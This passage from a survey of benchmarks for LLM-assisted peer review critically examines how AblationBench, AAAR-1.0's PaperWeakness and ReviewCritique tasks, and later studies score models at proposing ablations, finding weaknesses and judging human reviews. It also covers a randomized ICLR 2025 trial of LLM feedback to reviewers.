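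*AbGen* doesn't measure whether a model can decide which experiments a paper needs, because it tells the model which component to test. It is also expensive, because an expert has to read every design. Zhao and colleagues tried replacing the experts with LLM judges, but the judges' scores didn't match the experts'. GPT-4.1-mini gave each of the 18 models an average overall score between 4.65 and 4.96, while the experts' averages ranged from 3.28 to 4.11. The best judge they tried, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a correlation of only 0.31 with the experts' overall scores on individual designs.

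People can help a model repair a bad design. After an expert wrote up to 50 words of feedback on each of 20 failed designs, GPT-4o's soundness score rose from 2.0 to 4.6. Part of that gain may come simply from trying again, since Zhao and colleagues picked designs that had scored badly and did not compare the revisions with second attempts made without feedback.

### Using reviewers' requests as the reference

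*AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tests whether a model can propose ablations as an author and as a reviewer. In the author task, the model reads 83 papers up to the end of the method section and proposes five ablations for each, which the benchmark compares with the experiments the authors themselves call ablations. In the reviewer task, it reads 350 complete ICLR submissions and proposes two missing ablations for each, which the benchmark compares with those the human reviewers asked for.

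The updated results include GPT-5.4, which is much newer than the models in the ExperimentDesign results, though no longer OpenAI's best. It had the highest F1 on both tasks, scoring 0.39 on the author's task and 0.31 on the reviewer's from a single prompt. Models were better at suggesting that authors remove a component than at suggesting a sensible replacement.

Abramovich and Chechik also checked how much the author reference leaves out. Of 105 proposals by GPT-5.4, 58 matched the reference and only 7 more were valuable. Counting those seven raises precision from 55% to 62%, a much smaller correction than in ExperimentDesign. The likely reason is that ablations are a narrower kind of experiment. A method has only so many main parts, and authors usually test the obvious ones. Many of the unmatched proposals only varied a setting, such as the size of a component, without testing the paper's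 central idea. (The 55% comes from 21 development papers. Precision on the test papers was 35%, so either the development papers were easier or the matching there was more generous.)

Ten PhD students also did the author's task, on one paper each, and got an F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4. The students chose from a set of 15 papers, so they may have picked familiar topics. But they could hardly have predicted so many of the authors' choices if those choices were mostly a matter of taste, so a low score against the authors' list of ablations is some evidence of a weakness in the model.

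Scores on the reviewer's task are harder to interpret. In 41 of 50 papers that Abramovich and Chechik checked, the authors accepted the reviewers' requests and added the experiments. This shows that the requests were mostly feasible, but not that they were useful, because authors who want a paper accepted have good reason to run an experiment they consider pointless. More than half of the papers have only one requested ablation. A model that suggests that ablation and one other normally gets a precision of 50%, however good the other suggestion is. Reviewers of the same paper mostly raise different issues, so another set of reviewers might well have asked for the model's second suggestion. Nobody measured how well people do on this task, so it isn't clear whether the score of 0.31 is below human level.

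The software shuffles the order of the items, and then three models vote on whether a proposal matches the reference. Their agreement with people (kappa) was 0.66 on the author's task and 0.57 on the reviewer's. This agreement is high enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to rank models that are two or three points apart.

The best model, GPT-5.4, had an average F1 of 0.35 across the two tasks, whether it was given a single prompt or run as an agent that could open files and run commands. Some weaker models did much worse as agents, and runs with more steps were no better than shorter ones. The agents had little to gain from their tools because the single prompt already contained the paper's text. Neither version could run the paper's code, which might let an agent remove a component and see what happens before deciding whether the ablation is worth requesting.

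## Testing the weaknesses a model finds in a paper

PaperWeakness, the third task in AAAR-1.0, comes closest to ordinary reviewing. A model lists the weaknesses of a conference submission, and the benchmark compares this list with what the human reviewers wrote. In ExperimentDesign, an LLM judge decided whether two items matched. Here, Lou and colleagues measured text similarity instead, which is much cheaper for nearly a thousand papers but makes the scores hard to interpret.

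### Where the human lists came from

Lou and colleagues downloaded 3,779 submissions to ICLR 2023 and picked 1,000, half accepted and half rejected, spread evenly over the conference's 13 subject tracks. GPT-4 copied the weaknesses from each review word for word. In 200 cases checked by hand, it had missed at most 1% of the weaknesses. The reviews of seven papers listed no weaknesses, which left 993 papers. Each paper has 3.8 reviewers on average, and each reviewer lists 4.8 weaknesses, so a model has about 18 human criticisms to match per paper.

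If a reviewer made the same point twice, the researchers kept both copies because they reasoned that repetition signals importance and a model should lose more for missing a repeated point. They did not check whether the criticisms were right, so a model gets credit for repeating a human reviewer's mistake.

Authors' source files are rarely public for papers under review, so the text had to come from PDFs. The text averages 9,811 words per paper, but the shortest input has only 24, so extraction must have failed for at least one paper.

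### How the match scores work

Suppose the model lists m weaknesses, p₁ to pₘ, and the paper has r reviewers. Reviewer k lists nₖ weaknesses, and gⱼᵏ is the j-th of them. The function sim is the SentenceBERT similarity that ExperimentDesign uses for explanations.

- S-Precision = (1/m) Σᵢ (1/r) Σₖ maxⱼ sim(pᵢ, gⱼᵏ). For each of the model's weaknesses, find the most similar one in each reviewer's list, average over the reviewers, then average over the model's list.
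- S-Recall = (1/r) Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σⱼ maxᵢ sim(gⱼᵏ, pᵢ). For each human weakness, find the most similar one in the model's list, average over that reviewer's list, then average over the reviewers.

S-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Lou and colleagues kept the reviewers' lists separate to preserve the differences between their perspectives. A point that all the reviewers made counts for more than one that only a single reviewer made.

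These scores give every weakness partial credit for its nearest neighbour, however poor the match. Ordinary precision and recall would require deciding whether two criticisms are the same.

### Measuring repetition and generic criticism

A model could earn a decent match score with remarks that suit almost any paper, such as a request for more datasets. To detect this, Lou and colleagues used ITF-IDF, a measure that some of them had introduced in *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It adapts a formula from text search that gives more weight to words that are rare in other documents.

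Each weakness gets the score log(m/O) × log(w/R), where m is the number of weaknesses in its list and w is the number of papers. O is the sum of the weakness's similarities to every item in its own list, including itself. R is the sum of its highest similarity to any item in each paper's list, including its own list. The final score is the average of these scores within each list, averaged over all papers.

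Take a model that writes five weaknesses for each of 100 papers. Assume that two versions of the same point have a similarity of 0.95 and that different points have a similarity of 0. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

| Weakness | O | R | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to the paper and made once | 1 | 1 | 1.61 × 4.61 | 7.41 |
| Specific to the paper, but all five items restate it | 4.80 | 1 | 0.04 × 4.61 | 0.19 |
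| Made once, but present in all 100 lists | 1 | 95.05 | 1.61 × 0.05 | 0.08 |

Because the score is a product, a weakness needs high values for both factors to score well. Milder repetition lowers the score less. If only two of the five items make the same point, each still scores 4.3.

The formula gives a list with only one item a score of zero, because m and O are both 1. A reviewer who reports a single fatal error in a proof would therefore get the same score as one who writes the same five generic remarks about every paper. Longer lists also have a higher maximum score, because log(m) grows with the length of the list.

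The scores also depend heavily on a similarity threshold that is missing from the formulas in the AAAR-1.0 paper. Du and colleagues ignored any similarity below the threshold, which they usually set at 0.5. The same human reviews scored 1.22 with no threshold, 6.04 at 0.5 and 9.50 at 0.99, though humans stayed ahead of the three models at every setting. Lou and colleagues probably used a threshold too, because they report 7.69 for human reviews. Without a threshold, a list of 18 weaknesses could score no more than about 3.5 if each had a similarity of even 0.3 to its best match in the average other paper. *TreeReview* (2025), which reuses the measure, includes the threshold in its formula.

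ITF-IDF scores from different studies are therefore not comparable. Lou and colleagues report a score of 5.95 for GPT-4o on PaperWeakness, while *DIAGPaper* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) reports 10.52 on the same benchmark. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, the two scores are 1.17 and 9.97. Comparing a model with people requires scoring both with the same code, papers and threshold.

### Results from 2024 and early 2025

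| Reviewer | S-Precision | S-Recall | S-F1 | ITF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | not given | not given | not given | 7.69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.97 | 55.08 | 48.75 | 5.88 |
| o1-preview | 42.54 | 57.08 | 48.62 | 5.63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.97 | 56.00 | 47.85 | 3.91 |
| GPT-4o | 42.09 | 55.48 | 47.73 | 5.95 |
| o3-mini | 42.00 | 51.99 | 46.33 | 5.85 |
| AI Scientist (GPT-4o) | 40.02 | 51.91 | 45.05 | 2.23 |
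| Mixtral | 44.59 | 42.23 | 43.23 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 | 43.19 | 42.70 | 42.78 | 2.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.80 | 40.77 | 42.03 | 1.17 |

S-F1 varies only from about 42% to 49%, although the models range from a small open one to the best commercial models of the time. Almost all of the difference comes from recall, and Lou and colleagues attribute the commercial models' higher recall to their longer lists. Precision hardly varies, and the model with the highest precision, Mixtral, has the lowest diversity. This may be because a vague remark somewhat resembles something in every reviewer's list, while a specific one resembles only the list of a reviewer who noticed the same thing.

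Diversity scores distinguish the models much better. All the models scored below the human reviewers, whose score is if anything slightly too low because their lists still contain repeated points. The gap is consistent with the common complaint that AI reviews are generic.

The only agent framework in the test was the reviewing component of The AI Scientist, a system that automates research from idea to finished paper. This component has the model reflect on its own answer and combines several answers into one. Using GPT-4o, it did worse than GPT-4o alone on every measure, including diversity (2.23 versus 5.95). Perhaps combining answers keeps the points they share, which tend to be the obvious ones, but nobody tested this. The extra steps were prompting techniques, so the result is weak evidence about agents that run code or search the literature.

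### Reading the paper in pieces

For the results in the table, Lou and colleagues split each paper into pieces of 3,000 words (2,000 for open models), asked the model for the weaknesses of each piece separately, and merged the answers. They compared this "split-combine" method with two simpler ones.

| What GPT-4o read | S-Precision | S-Recall | S-F1 | ITF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper in pieces of 3,000 words | 42.09 | 55.48 | 47.73 | 5.95 |
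| Only the first 3,000 words | 43.45 | 48.54 | 45.74 | 5.92 |
| Up to 20,000 words at once | 42.97 | 48.51 | 45.47 | 6.02 |

Lou and colleagues looked through the outputs and concluded that a model given the full text often neglects important sections, while splitting the paper makes it consider each part. They may well be right, but longer lists could also explain the scores. A paper of average length makes four pieces, so the model answers four times and lists more weaknesses. Adding an item can never lower S-Recall, because the formula takes the best match for each human weakness. Splitting improved only recall and slightly lowered precision, as we would expect from a longer list even if the model had read nothing more carefully. To separate the two explanations, a tester could merge four lists that are each based on the whole paper, or cut all the lists to the same length, as Liang and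 colleagues did in their comparison with human reviewers.

More surprisingly, GPT-4o scored as well on the first 3,000 words as on the whole paper. Either it made little use of the other two thirds, or the measure can't distinguish a criticism based on the experiments from one guessed from the introduction. Splitting a paper can also lead to false criticisms that would hardly affect these scores. For example, a model that sees only the method section may complain that the paper has no ablations when they appear two pages later.

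Adding images of figures and tables made little difference. Figures helped one of the two models that could process images, and tables slightly lowered the scores of both. Human reviewers identify only about one weakness per paper that concerns a figure or table, so there was little to gain from adding them.

### A high floor and a low ceiling

Suppose that any two criticisms of the same paper have a similarity of about 0.4 because they share its subject and vocabulary. A model that found nothing the reviewers found would then score about 40%. Now suppose a second model copies one of four reviews word for word, and the other three reviewers raised different points. Each item gets 1 from the copied review and 0.4 from each of the others, so S-Precision is (1 + 3 × 0.4) ÷ 4, or 55%, and S-Recall is the same. A real human review would therefore score only 15 points higher than a review that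 matched none of the reviewers' points.

The 0.4 is an assumption, but this case is plausible, since reviewers of the same paper mostly raise different issues. For the same reason, a score of 48% could be close to what a person would get. Lou and colleagues could have checked this by scoring each reviewer against the others, but they published no human match score. The floor is just as easy to measure, by scoring the weaknesses a model finds against reviews of a different paper in the same field, as Liang and colleagues did with their own matching method.

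Zou and colleagues provide indirect evidence of a high floor. They ran several AI reviewers on papers for which experts had already checked the human reviews sentence by sentence, and used the same kind of similarity score to compare the output with the valid and the invalid human criticisms. MARG, a system that divides a paper among several agents, scored 45.11 against the valid criticisms and 42.73 against the invalid ones. Reviewer2, another AI reviewer, scored 44.07 and 41.30. It seems more likely that most of the score comes from discussing the same paper than that both systems repeat invalid human criticisms nearly as often as valid ones.

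Zou and colleagues' own system, DIAGPaper, does somewhat better. One agent writes criteria specific to the paper under review, a separate reviewer agent applies each criterion, and an agent playing the author disputes every weakness for up to three rounds. This process eliminates about 60% of the weaknesses, and the system ranks the rest by severity. It scored 50.23 against the valid criticisms. Zou and colleagues don't report the raw score against the invalid ones, but an adjusted version of it implies about 40. On PaperWeakness, DIAGPaper reached an S-F1 of 51.89, compared with 47.43 for GPT-4o in the same study. That gap of about 4.5 points is more than half the spread between the best and worst of the original models.

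Neither kind of score measures whether a criticism is true. Mistral-7B wrote that a paper on COCO-LM, a method for training language models, claimed better accuracy on two named tests but made no significant contribution to method or theory. Zou and colleagues call this factually incorrect. But ITF-IDF would probably reward it, because it names the method and the tests, so few reviews of other papers would contain anything similar. Valid criticisms can also score badly. Three PhD students examined 50 weaknesses, found by various systems, that matched the human reviews poorly. They judged 88.9% of DIAGPaper's and 71.4% of GPT-4o's to be real issues. These percentages are based on only about ten weaknesses per system, but they suggest that a weakness with a poor match is often a valid point that the reviewers didn't make.

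### Deciding when two criticisms are the same

The simplest fix is a cut-off like the one in *EGTR-Review* (2026), which counts a human comment as found only if its best match exceeds a set similarity, so unrelated points earn no credit. But Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* that text similarity can be too low when two people word the same objection differently. They have an LLM judge compare the points one by one. By this method, a team of agents built on GPT-4o mini showed a 15.51% gain in coverage over a single prompt. One of the agents could read later papers that cited the one under review, though, so part of the gain may come from hindsight, which no reviewer has at submission.

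An LLM judge needs a rule for how similar two review points must be to count as a match. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), one broad compliment from Llama 4 Scout matched six separate strengths that human reviewers had named, so the study bases its main comparison on weaknesses, where broad statements cause less trouble. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) sorts all weaknesses into 14 themes instead of matching individual points. This can show what reviewers pay attention to. For example, human reviewers complained more often than LLMs about missing analysis of computing costs. However, two objections to a paper's theory count as the same theme even if they concern different theorems.

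Most of these scores also treat every weakness as equally important. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), a study of 20 computer architecture submissions, adds a version of recall that weights major concerns by 3, moderate ones by 2 and minor ones by 1. If reviewers raised two major, two moderate and four minor concerns, a model that finds only the two major ones has a recall of 25% but a weighted recall of 6/14, or 43%. A model that finds only the four minor ones has a recall of 50% but a weighted recall of 29%. Weighted recall ranks the first model higher, as an author surely would.

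### What newer models score

Three studies from 2026 tested newer models by matching individual points, and their results look contradictory.

Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, split human and AI reviews into single points and had an LLM judge decide which of the weaknesses raised by human reviewers each AI review also raised. GPT-5, with a single prompt, covered 93%, and the five models averaged 79%. GPT-5 also listed 10.2 weaknesses per review, compared with 5.6 for people, and the study did not measure how many of the extra ones were right. The 93% is suspiciously high, because Liu and colleagues found that human reviewers overlap little with one another. If the judge accepted loose matches, that would explain much of the difference. The judge was Gemma 3 12B, a small model that was also one of the five reviewers under test.

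Kim and colleagues' PeerReview Bench, a set of 78 papers, counts a human criticism towards recall only if two experts both rated it correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. Models are therefore not rewarded for repeating human mistakes, but experts have to rate every criticism, which is expensive.

In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of selection with a language model. They collected 23,215 criticisms of 989 ICLR submissions, about three fifths from human reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2, and had GPT-5.4 label each one. A criticism counts as good if its premises are correct and it raises at least a moderate doubt about one of the paper's main claims. By this standard, 27% were good, 28% were correct but not important enough, and 45% were not clearly correct. On a sample of 226 criticisms, GPT-5.4's labels agreed with those of three experts about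 as well as the experts agreed with one another.

Recall in this test is the share of the good criticisms that a model also makes. To count as a match, the model's point has to make essentially the same criticism at least as specifically. To measure precision, the LLM judge applies the two conditions directly to each of the model's points, so a valid criticism counts as right even if nobody else made it.

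| Study | Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Żurawicki and colleagues | GPT-5 | not measured | 93% |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 26.6% |
| Kim and colleagues | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53.4% | 37.7% |
| Ryu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 73.8% |
| Ryu and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash as judge | Claude Opus 5 | 27.3% | 54.2% |

The last two rows use the same model and test papers and differ only in the judge. Changing the judge lowers recall by almost 20 points, so a recall figure means little without the judge and the matching rule.

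A correct but minor criticism also fails this test, so the 29.3% doesn't mean that seven in ten of Claude Opus 5's criticisms were false. An author who wants every small error pointed out would find more than 29.3% of the list useful. The pass rate for the whole collection, most of which people wrote, is similar, at 27%.

Ryu and colleagues also trained a small model, PaperCritic-4B, to maximise F1 under these definitions. Its F1 was 45.1% (precision 47.4%, recall 51.4%), compared with 39.1% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4 both labelled the training data and graded the test, which could favour a model trained on its labels, but PaperCritic-4B kept its lead when Gemini 3.8 Flash did the grading.

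They then changed what the model was rewarded for. Without a reward for covering the reference criticisms, precision rose to 65.0% but recall fell to 10.3%. When they removed the check on whether the premises were correct, recall stayed at 53.0% and precision fell to 13.1%. Another version counted a criticism as precise only if it matched one on the reference list, which is how most earlier benchmarks define precision. Its F1 was 25.7%, little more than half that of the model whose criticisms the judge had assessed on their merits.

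## Testing whether a model can judge other people's reviews

PaperWeakness treats everything the human reviewers wrote as the reference answer, including their mistakes. ReviewCritique, the fourth task in AAAR-1.0, tests whether a model can find such mistakes. The model reads a paper and a human review of it, then flags the sentences that an area chair should not rely on. Lou and colleagues argue that this is the core of meta-reviewing, because an area chair has to identify the unreliable parts of the reviews and base the recommendation on the rest, not just summarize them.

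### How experts marked 11,376 sentences

Du and colleagues built the dataset in 2024 from 100 language-processing papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, half of which were accepted. They split the papers' 380 human reviews into 11,376 sentences. About 40 researchers, 15 of whom had been area chairs, marked each sentence as deficient or not and explained every deficient label. A sentence is deficient if it rests on a misreading of the paper, is unconstructive, is overly subjective or offensive, or claims a flaw without evidence.

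Two annotators worked separately on each paper after reading the submission, all its reviews, the authors' reply and the meta-review. Where they disagreed, a senior expert removed or rewrote the unconvincing labels. The researchers chose not to infer the labels from the authors' replies alone, because authors sometimes overstate their work or give in to a bad criticism to please the reviewer.

The experts marked only 6.27% of the sentences (713) as deficient, but 72% of the reviews contained at least one. An area chair who discarded every review with a deficient sentence would therefore keep only 28% of them. Of the 23 types of deficiency, three account for 61% of the cases: misunderstanding the paper, overlooking something stated in it, and making remarks that show a lack of expertise.

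### What was wrong with reviews written by models

Experts also marked 60 reviews by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus, covering 20 of the papers. All 60 had at least one deficient sentence. Each type of deficiency is best compared as a share of all sentences, because the models' reviews contain more than twice as many deficient sentences as people's reviews do. Du and colleagues instead report each type as a share of the deficient sentences, which makes models appear to misunderstand papers much less often than people do (9.87% against 22.86%).

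| Type of deficiency, as a share of all sentences | Human reviews | Model reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstands the paper | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Overlooks something the paper states | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Shows a lack of expertise | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Asks for work outside the paper's scope | 0.3% | 4.3% |
| Superficial | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Contradicts another part of the review | 0.04% | 1.2% |
| Has no basis in the paper | 0.02% | 1.1% |
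| All types | 6.3% | 14.0% |

By this count, misunderstandings of the paper were as common in the models' reviews as in people's. Most of the extra faults in the models' reviews were requests for experiments, tasks or languages outside the paper's scope. The comparison is rough because a separate group of annotators marked the models' reviews and may have been stricter. Nobody told these annotators that models had written the reviews, but they could have guessed.

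Human reviews had a higher share of deficient sentences for rejected papers (7.4%) than for accepted ones (5.3%), while the models' reviews had a higher share for accepted papers (17.7%) than for rejected ones (10.1%). Du and colleagues suggest this is because the models make the same generic criticisms of every paper, and these are more often wrong about a good one. The models also praised the writing of all 20 papers, including three that the human reviewers and the meta-reviewer agreed were hard to follow.

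### Two prompts and two ways to combine them

In the meta-review test, the model gets the paper's text, one review with numbered sentences, and the authors' replies. The experts could also consult the figures, the tables and the other reviews, which the model doesn't get. Du and colleagues used two prompts. Under Labeling-All, the model judges whether each sentence is deficient and gives a reason for each one that is. Under Select-Deficient, it lists only the deficient sentences, with reasons.

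The two sets of answers were then combined in two ways. Both "No" flags a sentence only if the model called it deficient under both prompts, while Either "No" flags it if the model did so under at least one. Claude 3 Opus had the best result of the six models tested.

| Claude 3 Opus | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling-All | 16.86% | 34.26% | 20.35% |
| Select-Deficient | 17.69% | 26.61% | 18.71% |
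| Both "No" | 17.14% | 18.70% | 15.78% |
| Either "No" | 16.94% | 42.12% | 21.99% |

(Each figure is an average over papers, so the F1 doesn't follow exactly from the precision and recall beside it.)

The highest F1 was 21.99%, with a precision of 16.94%, so the experts considered about five of every six flagged sentences sound. AAAR-1.0 reprinted these results in 2025 without testing newer models, so they reflect the models of early 2024 better than current systems.

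When only the sentences flagged under both prompts were kept, Claude 3 Opus's precision stayed at 17% and its recall fell by more than half. This filter should have removed many of the false alarms if they were random, so the model apparently wrongly flagged the same sentences both times. Asking it twice therefore did little to provide an independent check. Agreement helped GPT-4 somewhat more, raising its precision from 14.72% to 18.71%.

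### Why rare faults make for low precision

If the Either "No" averages held for the whole dataset, Claude 3 Opus would have caught about 300 of the 713 deficient sentences (42%) and flagged about 1,470 of the 10,663 sound ones (14%), so it could tell them apart to some extent. Its precision was low because deficient sentences, like wrong equations in a real paper, are rare, with about 15 sound sentences for each deficient one. If half of all sentences were deficient, the same error rates would give a precision of 75%.

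At the proportion of deficient sentences found in real reviews, an area chair would get about 18 flags for an average paper. Three would be right, and the model would miss four other deficient sentences. This is still better than flagging every sentence, which would give a precision of 6.27% and an F1 of 11.8%.

Claude 3 Opus's recall is less certain than its precision. Du and colleagues' counts for each type of deficiency add up to 432 sentences caught, or 61%. Averaging over papers may explain part of the gap, but for GPT-4 the two figures are almost the same.

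Claude 3 Opus caught 111 of 163 misunderstandings by reviewers and 100 of 140 cases where the reviewer had overlooked something. But it caught only 2 of 41 inaccurate summaries, and 2 of 20 cases where the reviewer praised writing that the annotators found unclear. It seems to have flagged mainly unfair criticism and missed undeserved praise. An area chair has to discount both, or a flawed paper with two careless, favorable reviews could be accepted.

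### Scoring explanations by shared words

A flag is much more useful with a good reason, because the area chair can then check the flag. Du and colleagues compared the models' reasons with the experts', but only for correctly flagged sentences. They used ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases, and BERTScore, which compares words by numerical representations of their meaning. Claude 3 Opus scored highest with the Select-Deficient prompt, at 20.18 on ROUGE for single words and 57.28 on BERTScore. Du and colleagues concluded that models can find some deficient sentences but struggle to say what is wrong with them.

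These scores only weakly support that conclusion. Suppose an expert writes "the ablation is in the appendix". A model that writes "the authors already ran this test" gives the same reason but shares only the word "the" with the expert. If it instead writes "the ablation is missing from the appendix", it contradicts the expert while using most of the same words. BERTScore handles differences in wording better, but the six models' scores ranged only from 55.23 to 57.28, which is too narrow to reveal much about their reasoning.

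Du and colleagues also report no human score for comparison. Two annotators had marked each paper separately, so one expert's reasons could have been scored against the other's. If two experts who agree would also score about 20 against each other, the models' explanations might be fine. A tester would learn more by having experts accept or reject each explanation, as Lou and colleagues did for the reasons in ExperimentDesign.

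### Newer tests of AI meta-reviewers

*ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) makes the task easier to judge by counting only misinformed points as faults. These are questions that the reviewed paper already answers and weaknesses that rest on a false premise. Fifteen graduate students spent 244 hours judging 657 points from reviews of 40 ICLR papers. They found 26.4% of the questions and 15.2% of the weaknesses to be misinformed. These faults are much more common than those in ReviewCritique, partly because *ReviewScore* leaves out summaries and strengths.

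A weakness listed in a review often mixes true and false statements, so people disagree about whether it is correct overall. A model therefore breaks each argument into its premises, including unstated ones, and a conclusion. The model translates these into formal logic, and a solver (a program that checks logical consistency) tests whether the conclusion follows. If it doesn't, or if the reconstruction distorts what the reviewer wrote, the model tries again, up to ten times. People and models then rate each premise separately, and an argument with any false premise counts as misinformed.

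For GPT-5, this raised the F1 on arguments from 0.218 to 0.481. Some of the gain may come from a change in the reference answer, because labels built from premises also replaced the human labels for whole arguments. But agreement on the five-point scale, which depends less on how common misinformed arguments are, also improved, with kappa rising from 0.182 to 0.353. Across all types of points, the eight models' F1 scores were between 0.38 and 0.48. The three annotators in each group didn't agree especially well either, which limits how high any model could score.

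Including the authors' replies raised Claude Sonnet 4's F1 on reviewers' arguments from 0.403 to 0.493 but made no difference on reviewers' questions. The models did not see appendices or figures, so they would have judged a question fair even if the appendix answered it.

Kim and colleagues report better results with newer models. They had AI meta-reviewers judge 908 criticisms that two experts had already rated.

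| Agreement on whether a criticism is | Claude Opus 4.7 with experts | Expert with expert |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 87.9% | 85.8% |
| Significant | 56.7% | 59.9% |
| Backed by enough evidence | 85.6% | 88.0% |

Most of the criticisms in the study were good, so this level of agreement with the experts may not show that Claude Opus 4.7 can meta-review as well as a human. Among the criticisms that only AI reviewers raised, experts rated 81.8% correct and 93.5% well evidenced. If the 908 criticisms were similar, a program that approved everything would agree with the experts nearly as often as Claude Opus 4.7 did. To know whether the model can find bad criticisms, we would need its precision and recall on those alone. This also matters for PeerReview Bench, where an AI meta-reviewer decides which criticisms count towards precision scores, including GPT-5.4's 93.8%.

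Other systems try to detect whether a review as a whole is deficient. *ReviewGuard* (2025) trains detectors on 24,657 real and 46,438 synthetic reviews. GPT-4.1 labelled the reviews, and people checked some of the labels. The reviews labelled deficient give lower scores, have a more negative tone and come from reviewers who report more confidence, so a detector could learn to flag harsh reviews even when they are right. *TADDLE* (2026) points out that surface features such as length and number of citations hardly help with reviews written by language models, because these are all equally polished. Its agent splits a review into segments and sends them to four specialised analysis tools.

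The polish of a review's writing also affects automatic measures of its quality. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) used a language model to rewrite 674 human reviews without changing their judgements, producing 4,044 versions. Many of the 29 measures tested scored the rewritten reviews differently, although all are supposed to assess content. Anyone testing an AI meta-reviewer can similarly reword a review and see whether the meta-reviewer's flags change.

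### Commenting on reviewers' drafts at ICLR 2025

A model can also give its objections to the reviewer while there is still time to fix the review. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomized trial at ICLR 2025. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2026, but the figures here come from the 2025 preprint.

The researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would get feedback. This selected 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these, the system posted comments on any vague criticisms, apparent misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the conference's program chairs could see the comments. Reviewers knew that a language model had written them and were free to ignore them.

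The system consisted of five calls to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two drafted comments independently, a third merged the drafts, a fourth removed inaccurate or nitpicking comments, and a fifth formatted the result. The comments then had to pass four automatic tests, one of which checked that they did more than restate the review. If they failed twice, the system posted nothing. Processing each review took about a minute and cost about 50 cents. 18,946 reviews received feedback, 2,692 needed none, and 829 failed the tests.

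Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the system gave no feedback on reviews it considered well written. Even if none of the reviewers it skipped made revisions, 22.4% of all reviewers selected for feedback did, so the effect is at least 13 percentage points.

| | Not selected for feedback | Selected for feedback |
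|---|---|---|
| Average change in review length | +7 words | +21 words |
| Average length of authors' rebuttal | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of reviewers' replies | 110 words | 116 words |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The differences in length are statistically significant, but the difference in acceptance between papers with no selected reviews and papers with at least one is not. Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer rebuttals as a sign of greater engagement, though authors could also have written more because they had more demands to answer.

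The evidence that the reviews got better comes from a smaller test, in which two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision without knowing which version was which. They preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But the test included only reviews where the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, and there was no comparison with revisions made without feedback. The revised reviews were probably also longer, and Thakkar and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to favour longer reviews. Nobody measured whether the revised criticisms were more often correct. Yang, Thelwall and He (2026) point out in *Beyond Human-Likeness* that feedback can be useful and actionable without focusing on the same scientific problems that a human expert would.

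### Why advising a reviewer is easier than overruling one

One ICLR reviewer objected that three theorems relied on a strong assumption. The system asked why the assumption was a problem in this setting and suggested giving examples. The reviewer then cited two earlier papers, one of which had analysed the problem without the assumption, and asked the authors what prevented them from doing the same. The expertise came from the reviewer. The system did not need to know whether the objection was right, because asking for a reason is sensible either way.

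Most of the feedback was of this kind. The system rarely commented on reviewers' misunderstandings, because it had to be certain of the mistake and quote the passage that proved it. Misunderstandings are the faults most like those in ReviewCritique, so the trial is weak evidence that a model can find them reliably.

Mistakes also do less harm when the reviewer decides whether to act on them. An LLM judge estimated that reviewers adopted only 17.7% of the system's 69,836 suggestions, yet the reviews still seem to have improved. Some unused suggestions were surely bad, but reviewers knew what their own comments meant and could dismiss those suggestions quickly. If an area chair had instead disregarded the sentences that Claude 3 Opus flagged, with a precision of 17%, they would have dropped about five sound sentences for each deficient one. One of those sound sentences might have been the only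 mention of a broken proof, and neither the reviewer nor the authors would necessarily find out that it had been ignored.

The advice can still do harm. Another reviewer complained that a method was tested only on image classification. The system suggested two questions about adapting the method to object detection and segmentation, and the reviewer pasted them in word for word. The complaint was the reviewer's own, but more detail makes an out-of-scope request look more reasonable. Such requests were the most common fault in the models' reviews, so a system like this would be more useful if it also checked scope.

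Even some critics of AI reviewing like the idea of automatic feedback on human reviews. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, wants human expert reviews without AI influence and would let editors discard reviews they strongly suspect a model wrote, but he cites the ICLR trial and suggests that journals consider such feedback.

### Help for area chairs

Conferences differ on how far AI may help with meta-reviews. AAAI piloted AI-written summaries of the reviewers' discussions at its 2026 conference. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, forbids using language models to write reviews or meta-reviews. It also tells area chairs to judge a review's quality and not just the reviewer's stated confidence, which is sensible if deficient reviews tend to come from more confident reviewers, as *ReviewGuard* found.

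A summary is less risky than a verdict on each sentence, but it can still obscure the one objection that matters. Some proposed tools would instead help area chairs navigate the reviews. *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026), an interview study with ICLR area chairs, asked them to rank several tools, including a check of each review against conference standards and a map that groups similar arguments from different reviews. Research on meta-reviewing is also moving beyond summaries. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey, cites work ranging from a 2022 system that generates meta-reviews from reviews and rebuttals to a 2026 proposal for supporting the decision through dialogue.

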